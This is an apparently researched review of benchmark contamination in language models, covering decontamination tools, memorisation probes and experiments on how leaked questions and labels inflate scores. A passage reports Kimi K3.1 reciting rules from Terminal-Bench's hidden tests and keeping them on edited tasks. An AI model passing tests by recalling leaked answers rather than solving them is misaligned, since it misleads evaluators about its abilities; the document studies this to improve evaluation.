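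Forum posts that don't mark the correct answer but are counted as input-and-label contamination lower the input-only count further, while answer keys far from their questions raise it. The input-only figures are more likely to be too low than too high, but nobody has measured by how much. Repeating the search with the questions alone and then reading the pages would be one way to check.

Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two open models for MMLU's questions, but not its answers. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's data and 1% in the data of its predecessor, OLMo 1. One source was an educational website with many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, along with answers and explanations. Godey and colleagues didn't sort the matches by whether the answer was present, so the 24% is an estimate of the share of questions that leaked with or without answers.

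For HellaSwag, they instead searched for the last sentence of the prompt followed by the correct continuation. They found 19% of the WikiHow items, typically with 12 copies each. Every match includes the label, so this search cannot find an input that leaked without its label.

### Decontamination tools

Developers also search their training data to remove benchmark items before training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that most still rely on searching for shared word sequences, which misses items whose words have been replaced with synonyms. The best-documented tool is decon, which *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced. It searches for the question, the answer and the passage separately. A match depends mainly on the question, and the answer or passage provides extra evidence when the question is short or has been edited. For multiple-choice items, decon uses the full text of the answer,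 not just its letter.

Developers of later models, including *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *FLUX* (2026), have adopted decon. Others have built their own procedures. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one for post-training data, the example conversations and tasks that a model trains on after pretraining. *Optimsyn* (2026), which is about generating synthetic training data, uses an older toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed decon.

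| Source | Data searched | Prompts, answers or both |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | selected data for a late stage of pretraining | both, mainly questions |
| *K2-Horizon* | all training data | both, with longer question sequences (8 tokens instead of 5) |
| *FLUX* | raw pretraining data | decon, settings not given |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | prompts from the later training stages | prompts only |
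| *Optimsyn* | validation examples | prompts as exact phrases, plus five-token sequences from each item |
| *MixtureVitae* | pretraining data | all benchmark text together |

Nemotron's developers went furthest in looking for reworded items. Their program compares each training prompt with the benchmark questions by shared word sequences and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If either score is high enough, another language model compares the two texts and classifies the prompt as a leak or not. K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

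Searching only the prompts is reasonable if the aim is to delete leaks, because each prompt in an example conversation is followed by an answer, and deleting the example removes both. But this search doesn't show whether the data contained only the benchmark's inputs or its labels too. Nemotron's search would also miss a benchmark question inside a model's reply.

The contamination rates that developers publish with these tools can look reassuringly small because they count documents, but the share of test items that leaked is more useful for judging a score. K2-Horizon's highest rate was 0.026% of documents. FLUX's developers found matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%. But those 243 documents contained 517 benchmark items, because one page can list several questions. Of these items, 322 were from MMLU, about 2% of that benchmark.

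### Probes for closed training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers can only probe their models for signs of memorisation. A probe may reveal a memorised input, a memorised label or neither, and its name often doesn't make clear which.

**Token probabilities.** A model tends to assign a high probability to text it was trained on, including the unusual words. Min-K%, a well-known probe, therefore averages the probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, such as the lowest 20%. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested it on models with known training data. They measured how often a dataset from the training data scored higher than one from outside it, where guessing would give 50%. Min-K% reached 78.5%, and the average probability of all tokens reached 75.7%. Neither is reliable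 enough to settle whether a model was trained on a benchmark, because predictable text also gets high probabilities.

If the tester scores only the question, a positive result is weak evidence that the model memorised the input. Scoring the answer after the question doesn't isolate a memorised label, because q(y|x) can also be high when the model is able to solve the problem, so easy items look like leaked ones. This may be why, in Li and colleagues' comparison, the Min-K% estimate of inflation on MMLU was nearly six times the figure from Llama 2's developers.

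**Completing a truncated question.** The tester gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5, a family of models Alibaba released in 2024, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so in 3.8%. Given only the first 40%, the Qwen model completed 39.2% of the problems.

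Newer problems provided a control. When given the first 60% of each question in a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, neither model completed any of them. The Qwen model completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 contest. Age alone doesn't explain the results, since it completed only 0.4% of the problems in Minerva Math, a benchmark from 2022. The rest of a question is easier to guess when less of it is missing, and Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME problems when given 80% of each. A probe that cuts off only the last few words therefore needs a control that uses newer problems.

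These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised inputs from MATH-500. The evidence about labels is less direct. Wu and colleagues also let the model continue writing and checked whether it reached the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, its rate was only 2%. However, a model that remembers the rest of a question can then solve it like any other, without having trained on the solution. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the model completes the question and works through it to the correct answer, 7.

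Wu and colleagues suspect that the solutions leaked too, since GitHub hosts the problems together with official solutions. Their other evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its answers. Even random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500. On newly generated problems made of long arithmetic expressions, only correct rewards steadily improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model to retrieve memorised answers. The experiment makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the model had memorised solutions, because they also found that much of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt's format, and the arithmetic problems are of a different kind.

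A better test for a memorised label is to change a number in the question so that the answer also changes. If the model still gives the old answer, it is probably recalling the label. Output that includes the benchmark's own solutions, such as the run of MMLU questions with correct answers that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced in 2026, is also better evidence.

**Item order.** Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a probe in 2023 that uses the order of the items in the benchmark file. The tester compares the probability the model gives the whole file in its published order with the probability it gives the file in random orders. If the items have no natural order and the model never trained on the file, the published order should be as likely as any other to receive the highest probability. Without a leak, the chance that the published order is more probable than all of 99 random orders is therefore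 1 in 100.

A positive result indicates that a copy of the file, or a long part of it, was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model can recall any particular question or answer. If the published file includes the labels, they probably leaked as well, but the probe doesn't measure this. The probe also cannot detect questions that leaked one at a time on separate web pages.

**Guessing a masked option.** In this probe the tester hides one option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. If the hidden option is wrong and the model reproduces it word for word, the model has probably memorised the input, because knowledge of the subject rarely determines the exact wording of a wrong option. If the hidden option is correct, the model may supply it just by knowing the answer. Neither result shows that the model has memorised which option is marked as correct.

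A related probe hides the question and shows the model only the options. The model may succeed just because the correct option stands out, for instance by being longer than the others, so success is not evidence of either kind of memory. Zawalski and colleagues add that such probes often miss real leaks.

**In-context examples.** Zawalski and colleagues' own method, CoDeC, relies on the effect of adding another item from the same benchmark to the prompt. With an unfamiliar benchmark, the extra item usually helps the model to predict the text, because it shows the style and format. With a memorised benchmark, there is little left to learn from it, and it can disrupt the model's recall. For each item x, the method calculates

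Δ(x) = log q(x | another item) − log q(x),

where each term is an average over the tokens of x. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets inside the training data from those outside it with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% on the same measure. Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because some unfamiliar datasets scored as high as 60%, though most scored below 20%.

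Even a very high score doesn't prove that the test items leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, its score was also high for MMLU questions that weren't in its training data. Training on similar synthetic questions can have the same effect. The score therefore shows familiarity with a type of text, not memorisation of a particular input or label. It is especially uninformative about short labels because, in an 80-token item with a single-letter label, the label contributes only one eightieth of the average.

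## What a model can do with a leaked input and its label

Training on a leaked question-answer pair makes the answer more probable after the question, and even a small increase can affect the score. Suppose a model with no information about Anderson gives each of the four letters in the ACT question a probability of about 25%. If training on copies of the flashcard page raises B to 40%, B becomes the most probable letter and the model gets the item right.

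A leaked answer can also leave the score unchanged. If the leaked answer is B and the model gives C 60% and B 10%, training on one copy of the page might raise B to 15%, but the model would still choose C. If the model would have chosen B anyway, the leak adds nothing to its score. Evidence that a model has stored a label therefore doesn't show that the label raised its score.

### Memorisation and exploitation

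Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured the two effects separately using BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in randomly hidden words in text. They pretrained it on Wikipedia together with a labelled benchmark, including one random part of the test set (the "seen" items) and leaving out another (the "unseen" items). A seen item looked like "I love it! 1", where 1 is the label. They then fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training examples and tested it on both parts.

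Memorisation is the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen items when the pretrained model fills in a hidden label, before fine-tuning. Exploitation is the same difference measured on the task itself, after fine-tuning. The model saw a random selection of the items, so seen and unseen items should be equally hard, and a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the leak.

Their main benchmark was SST-5, which grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. With 200 copies of the benchmark in a small pretraining text of 60 million Wikipedia tokens, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and 600 million Wikipedia tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was under 1. Exploitation never appeared when memorisation was 10 points or less, and higher memorisation didn't guarantee it. Exploitation also varied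 with the random seed for fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were among the three worst on unseen items, so relying on stored labels may make a model learn the task less well.

These figures probably understate the link between the two effects in current models. BERT was fine-tuned between pretraining and testing, whereas a zero-shot test involves no further training and comes close to measuring memorisation directly if the prompt looks like the leaked page. Magar and Schwartz also cite evidence that models like BERT memorise about a tenth as much as models that predict the next token. They got similar results when the label came before the text, but BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so this is weak evidence about a model that works from left to right.

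### Copies and the length of the answer

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a task in which the model has to write out a whole solution. They pretrained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162, and they trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies replaced web text, so the total number of training tokens stayed the same for each model size.

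With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, about the same as models without a leak. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. On both versions, scores fell to the level of models without a leak, at most 0.04%, so the models had not learned mathematics.

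They also measured the loss, which is the average of −log q per token over the reference solutions and falls as the model assigns them higher probability. One copy of the test set was enough to lower it. From the models without a leak, they estimated that the loss would level off at 3.59 however much computing power a developer used. Almost all the models with a leak, including those with a single copy, had a lower loss than this. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from five small models to unlimited computing power, but the lower loss shows that one copy had an effect, which Magar and Schwartz would call memorisation without exploitation.

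One reason is that a long label is harder to use than a short one. Suppose the model gives every token of a memorised solution a probability of 99% and picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. It then reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In practice the probabilities change along the way, because each correct token makes the rest easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token number t of a solution roughly follows

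L(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α),

where E, A and α depend on the model's size and the number of copies. The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is then about

exp(−[L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)]).

If E is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is greater than 1, the later tokens become certain so quickly that the sum stops growing, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Only heavily contaminated models reached that stage.

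Recitation is also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. Scores hardly changed up to a temperature of 0.56. At 1, they fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 in models with 10 copies or fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that raising the temperature could expose memorised solutions. But their clean models solved almost no problems at any temperature, so the experiment doesn't show how much a higher temperature would lower the scores of a model with real mathematical ability. A capable model also doesn't need to recite the whole solution. The scorer checks only the final answer, so the model could remember one decisive step and work out the rest.

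### Model size and later training

To test short answers, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, each with its correct answer, at random places in the training text. Depending on its group, a question appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times (the paper also gives the 32 as 36). They left out 10,000 questions. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

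| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added almost 16 points to the two larger models' scores, whereas ten copies of MATH barely changed scores. A model choosing among a few given options needs only a small shift in probability to pick the right one, and it can't make an error partway through the answer.

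The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 estimate of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing power. Most developers now train for much longer. Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Later training can erase the effect of a leak. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies added 18 points, but at 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the same 12 copies had no detectable effect.

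In another run, all the copies appeared near the start of training, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After about five more Chinchilla amounts of new, clean text, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of clean text.

They then took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and added four copies of four benchmarks to its training data. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The gain was no longer significant on Winogrande and ARC-Easy, but about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The larger model needed more text to forget, as a version with 1.2 billion parameters followed almost the same curve on about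 a sixth of the tokens, which matches the ratio of their sizes.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ. The direct contribution of a leaked page therefore shrinks after T steps to a fraction

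(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

of its original size. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product predicts. Bordt and colleagues applied it to the known or assumed settings of large models and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. That is limited comfort for anyone testing the Llama model, because a leak in the other 90% could still count.

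Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies spread through the training text raised accuracy by only about 1 point, but 144 copies raised it by 19 points. The effect grew with model size across four models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These results support the claim that long training removes the effect of small leaks, but they don't support it for questions that recur throughout training.

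Magar and Schwartz found that leaks in the first third of pretraining caused the most exploitation, up to 17 points, and leaks in the last third caused none, whereas Bordt and colleagues found that early leaks had the least effect and evenly spread ones the most. The learning rate explains some of this difference. BERT's learning rate fell steadily during pretraining, so late copies changed the weights less. When Magar and Schwartz kept it constant, late leaks had more effect. They also found that smaller batches, which give each example more influence on an update, increased both memorisation and exploitation. The other important difference is that Magar and Schwartz fine-tuned the model before testing it, which can bring back labels it seemed to have forgotten.

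### The share of the training text

Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain in *The Contamination Paradox* why a leak can have a large effect in one experiment and none in another. In their account, memorisation depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and on how much memorising the test set would reduce its training loss. That reduction depends on the test set's share of the training text, which they call the dose. Adding clean text lowers the dose even if the number of copies of the test set stays the same.

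In the MATH experiment, one copy of the test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 20% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. (The 3,162 copies would fill 4.4 billion tokens, more than any but the largest model trained on.) Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a 2% share of that would take over 200,000 copies. A model of that size would presumably need a much smaller share, because the larger models in the experiment needed less than the smaller ones. How much smaller is unknown, so a tester can't use 100 copies as a general threshold.

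Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how longer training affects loss on MATH, using up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data. More fresh text lowered the loss of models trained on few or no copies and raised it for models trained on many. The threshold was 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

A model may still be able to reproduce leaked questions after long training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80% of the questions in GSM8K and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a school science test, along with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out under 1% of the GSM8K questions and none of the OpenBookQA questions. Neither developer's training text is public, so the difference could come from how many copies of the questions it contained, when they appeared in training, or both. Timing is a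 particular worry because developers often save carefully selected text for the last stage of pretraining, and quality filters tend to favour benchmark questions.

### Leaks in different words

In most of these experiments, the leaked text had the same form as the test. Schaeffer and colleagues put "Problem:" and "Solution:" before the two parts of each leaked item, as in the test prompt, and Bordt and colleagues inserted the same texts they later scored. These results may therefore overstate the effect of a leak on an ordinary web page. Few-shot prompts also differ from an ordinary leak because they put solved examples before the question, which can disrupt recall. CoDeC uses this effect to detect contamination.

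The collapse on reworded MATH problems suggests that even a small mismatch removes the benefit, but larger models can benefit more from a reworded leak. Bordt and colleagues mention a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose accuracy rose by more than 20 points after Shuo Yang and colleagues trained it on rephrased benchmark questions in 2023. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes similar experiments with semantic duplicates, items with the same meaning in different words. A later summary of that work, *soft contamination*, reports that gains reached 22 points and that the results held for Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

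The gains were almost as large on items from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. Recall of particular labels can't explain those gains, so the models must have learned something about the benchmark's style or typical problems. The improvement generally didn't carry over to related benchmarks. A reworded leak can therefore inflate a score even if the model hasn't memorised any labels, and comparing leaked and unleaked items from the same benchmark would miss most of the effect.

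### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Before people use a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, and many then apply reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how these stages change the effects of an earlier leak. They continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens, and another version with no copies.

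The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first, but by the end of pretraining they were about level with the clean models' scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no test items, and the gap returned. It was above 2 points in almost every case and reached about 4 in one. The contaminated models had retained the leaked information through the later clean text, even though their scores no longer showed it. This may also be why early leaks mattered so much in Magar and Schwartz's experiments, where BERT gained more from early-leaked labels after fine-tuning than it could recall before fine-tuning.

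Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had different effects. In fine-tuning, the model learned from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded them mainly for being correct and in the right format. To see whether the contaminated models had become better at the underlying tasks, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models' advantage grew only on the leaked benchmarks, so the increase was inflation. After reinforcement learning, the advantage grew on the other benchmarks too, though by less. In the larger models, fine-tuning produced more inflation, and reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over better to the other benchmarks.

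Some of that wider gain may come from the experiment's design. The leaked copies used the exact test prompt, and a memorised GSM8K solution could help with an altered version of the same problem. The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and at 60% accuracy the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way for the difference between two models, without counting variation between training runs. No single gap of 2 or 3 points is convincing, but the same pattern in two model families and two kinds of task is harder to attribute to chance.

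Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of a leak. Fine-tuning on the MATH training set lowered the loss on the test set when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of the test set. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above 10 it raised the loss. On problems with changed numbers, however, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and because the models were small, the forgetting affected the test loss more than the improvement did.

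This doesn't contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim, whose models were trained on only five copies and then on a great deal of clean text, so they had little exact recall left to lose. A model that can recite the test set may well do worse after any further training. A drop in the test score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model is forgetting a memorised benchmark, though a developer would normally take it as a sign of damage.

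### Leaked labels that differ from the test's

Training on a page makes the model more likely to give the label printed there, whether or not it is correct. A model that memorised "Answer: C" from a website that reordered the options will choose C in the test, even if the benchmark's answer is B. Forum users also give wrong answers, and answer keys contain mistakes.

Such a leak can raise or lower the overall score, depending on how accurate the model would have been without it. Suppose the model always repeats the leaked label, and a fraction w of these labels differ from the test's. Its accuracy on the leaked items is 1 − w. If its accuracy on them would otherwise have been a, the leak lowers the score whenever w is greater than 1 − a. For a model that would have got 60% right, the leak lowers the score only if more than 40% of the leaked labels differ from the test's, but for one that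 would have got 95% right, the threshold is 5%.

An example from image recognition shows how large the effect might be. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for images that were in both the training set and the validation set, which researchers use for testing. They found 789 identical images among the 50,000 for validation, and 778 of these had a different label in the training set. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, had this accuracy:

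| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.37% |
| Leaked, same label | 11 | 100% |
| Leaked, different label | 778 | 29.18% |
| Without the leaked images | 49,211 | 81.18% |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that the classifier had memorised the training labels. Near-identical images gave similar results, with 96% accuracy on the 812 whose labels matched and 31% on the 868 whose labels didn't. But an image with two different labels may be hard to classify, for instance because it shows two objects, so a classifier that had never trained on these images might also do badly on them. Counting how often the wrong answer was the label from the training set would be a better test of memorisation.

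Stronger evidence of this kind exists for a current language model, Kimi K3.1. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to carry out on a computer and scores the results with hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, according to a 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker cited in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A hidden rule isn't a complete label, but the scorer checks it, so remembering it helps on the original task and causes a failure on the edited one.

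Benchmark labels are sometimes wrong. If a wrong label leaked with its question, a model gets the point by recalling that label and loses it by working out the correct answer.

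## What a model can do with a leaked input alone

A model often can't learn anything about the answer from a leaked question alone, such as the forum post about ACT. But some inputs contain information about their labels, and a developer can also use leaked questions to generate the missing answers.

### When inputs carry information about labels

Suppose that one set of parameters, a, determines which inputs occur, p(x), and another set, b, determines which labels go with them, p(y|x). Suppose also that knowing a gives no information about b. The probability of a collection of unlabelled inputs then depends only on a, so by Bayes' rule

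p(b | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(b).

In mathematical form, the objection is that whenever a and b are unconnected, collecting more inputs does not change a learner's beliefs about the labels.

An example shows what can happen when they are connected. Let x be the number of words of praise in a film review and y whether the reviewer liked the film. A learner has two labelled reviews, a negative one with x = 0 and a positive one with x = 7. It puts the boundary halfway between them, at 3.5, and classifies every review above that as positive. The test consists of ten reviews:

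- five from people who disliked the film, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5
- five from people who liked it, with x = 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

The learner gets the reviews with 4 and 5 wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Now suppose it trains on the ten test inputs without their labels. They form two clusters with a gap between 5 and 8. If the learner assumes that reviews in the same cluster have the same label, it moves the boundary to the middle of the gap, at 6.5, and its accuracy rises to 100%.

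Now let x be a student's exam mark and y whether the student passed. As before, the learner's two labeled examples are at 0 and 7, now a fail and a pass, and the test consists of the same ten marks. The class has a weaker and a stronger group, but the examiners set the pass mark at 4 without considering the groups. The original boundary of 3.5 classifies all ten students correctly. Moving it to 6.5 wrongly fails the students with 4 and 5, and accuracy drops to 80%.

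The two examples have identical inputs, so the inputs alone cannot determine whether the learner should move the boundary. Moving it is justified only if there is some other reason to believe that the clusters match the labels.

### Causal and anticausal tasks

One such reason is the direction of cause and effect. A reviewer likes or dislikes a film and then writes the review, so the label causes the input. In the exam, the input causes the label, because the mark decides whether the student passes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that this direction determines whether unlabelled inputs can help. In their terms, causal learning means predicting an effect from its cause, and anticausal learning means predicting a cause from its effect.

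They assume that a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Examiners can apply a pass mark of 4 to any class, so the marks contain no information about the rule. In causal learning, p(x) describes the cause and p(y|x) the mechanism, so a better estimate of p(x) is no use for predicting y. In anticausal learning, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y), and the distribution of inputs mixes them:

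p(x) = p(liked) p(x|liked) + p(disliked) p(x|disliked).

Unlabelled reviews contain information about how each group of reviewers writes, and Bayes' rule turns this into information about p(y|x). The learner still needs some labels to match each cluster of reviews to a group, although a language model may already have learned that people praise films they like.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against published results. In regression problems, where the label is a number, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they considered anticausal. If unlabelled data had no effect, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 1.6%. On the nine datasets they considered causal, unlabelled data usually made little difference. They sorted the datasets by their own judgement, but before the analysis. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reports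 that extra unlabelled inputs may even slow causal learning down.

Schölkopf and colleagues also noted a possible exception relevant to leaked test items, which is that a method that uses the test inputs themselves might improve predictions regardless of causal direction. One possible reason is that a learner with little data has to prefer simple rules, and knowing where the test inputs lie lets it choose a rule that fits well there.

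*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) tested the theory on language tasks, generally treating whichever text came first as the cause. Summarisation is causal because someone writes the summary after the article, while judging the sentiment of a review is anticausal. Translation can be either, depending on which text is the original, and so can question answering. For SQuAD, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question about it, so predicting the answer is anticausal. In Natural Questions, a benchmark built from search queries, the questions came first, so predicting the answer is causal. By the same logic, answering an exam question is anticausal if its author started from a fact and wrote the question to fit.

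Jin and colleagues collected 105 published results on adding unlabelled data to labelled training data. The average improvement was 1.70 points for the 50 anticausal results and 0.04 for the 55 causal ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). But the causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so causal direction poorly predicts the effect on a single benchmark. Jin and colleagues warn that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

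In an experiment of their own, they encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They then added noise to either the English or the encrypted text, which made that text the effect. Unlabelled data raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100, by 38 points when the model predicted the cause and by only 2 to 4 points when it predicted the effect. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because the training on unlabelled data consisted of removing noise from text, which the model also had to do to predict the cause.

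In these studies, the models learned a task from labelled examples and a separate pool of unlabelled ones. A large language model trains on so much text that a few thousand leaked inputs will usually add little to its estimate of p(x). They are more likely to matter if the benchmark's topic or style is rare in the rest of the training data.

### Adapting to a topic and style

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) measured how much a model improves with further pretraining on texts like those in the test. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for 100 passes over the texts of a task's training set without the labels, a step they call task-adaptive pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on the labelled examples.

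It improved scores on all eight classification tasks, by 0.5 to 4.4 points. The largest gain was on ACL-ARC, where the model decides why one research paper cites another, and the score rose from 63.0 to 67.4. On IMDB film reviews, the score rose only from 95.0 to 95.5.

Extra pretraining helped only when the texts closely resembled the test. In ChemProt, a model must identify the relations between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts. RoBERTa scored 81.9 on it without extra pretraining. Pretraining on ChemProt's own texts raised the score to 82.6, but pretraining on another biomedical task's texts lowered it to 80.4.

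The size of the gain also depended on the number of texts. On RCT, a task that uses abstracts of medical trials, 500 unlabelled texts raised the score from 79.3 to 79.8, while about 180,000 raised it to 83.4. Most leaked benchmarks are closer in size to the 500-text collection.

Palavalli and colleagues expect leaked test inputs to improve scores in the same way, by adapting the model to the test's domain. However, Gururangan and colleagues used only training texts, so their results don't show whether a model gains anything more from seeing the exact test inputs.

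### Training on the test inputs themselves

Vladimir Vapnik formalised transductive learning in a 1998 book. Its only aim is to label a particular set of inputs that the learner already has. Ouchi, Suzuki and Inui (2019), in *Transductive Learning of Neural Language Models for Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*, give the example of a company that wants to process the customer reviews it has already received. Training a model on the text of those reviews is a sensible way to do this.

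Researchers trained ELMo, an early language model, further on the unlabelled test sentences, then used it as part of a model for each of two tasks: dividing a sentence into phrases, and working out who did what to whom. They repeated this for seven kinds of text, from news reports to telephone conversations. Scores rose by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the task and the text used to train the rest of the model.

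As a control, they trained ELMo on the same number of sentences of the same kind from outside the test set. Training on the actual test sentences gave scores 0.2 to 0.7 points higher. Averaged over both tasks, more than half of the total gain therefore depended on having the exact inputs.

In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) found no such advantage in text classification. Dubey gave BERT and GPT-2 extra pretraining on 50 to 500 texts, either the unlabelled test texts or independent texts from the same source, and then trained them on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Over 25 tasks, extra pretraining on independent texts raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the setting. Using the test texts instead changed that accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with an average of about 0.01 over all 16 settings.

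Dubey also tried a zero-shot version with Mistral 7B, a larger and more recent model, and included the test's instructions in the pretraining text. This also produced no evidence that the test texts inflated the score.

The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. Ouchi and colleagues' models had to label individual words and phrases, so training on the exact sentence could help, for instance if it contains an unusual name. A model that sorts whole texts into a few classes depends less on any particular word. For classification at least, Dubey's results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the type of text, and a developer can get that benefit without any test inputs.

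### Lowering perplexity on the test inputs

A language model uses the same weights to estimate p(x) and p(y|x), even if the two have no connection in the world. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based a method on this in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*. Shortly before the test, they train the model to lower its perplexity on the unlabelled test questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (the average −log q per token).

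Suppose the model takes one training step of size η on the question x. The log-probability of an answer y then changes by approximately

η · ∇log q(x) · ∇log q(y|x).

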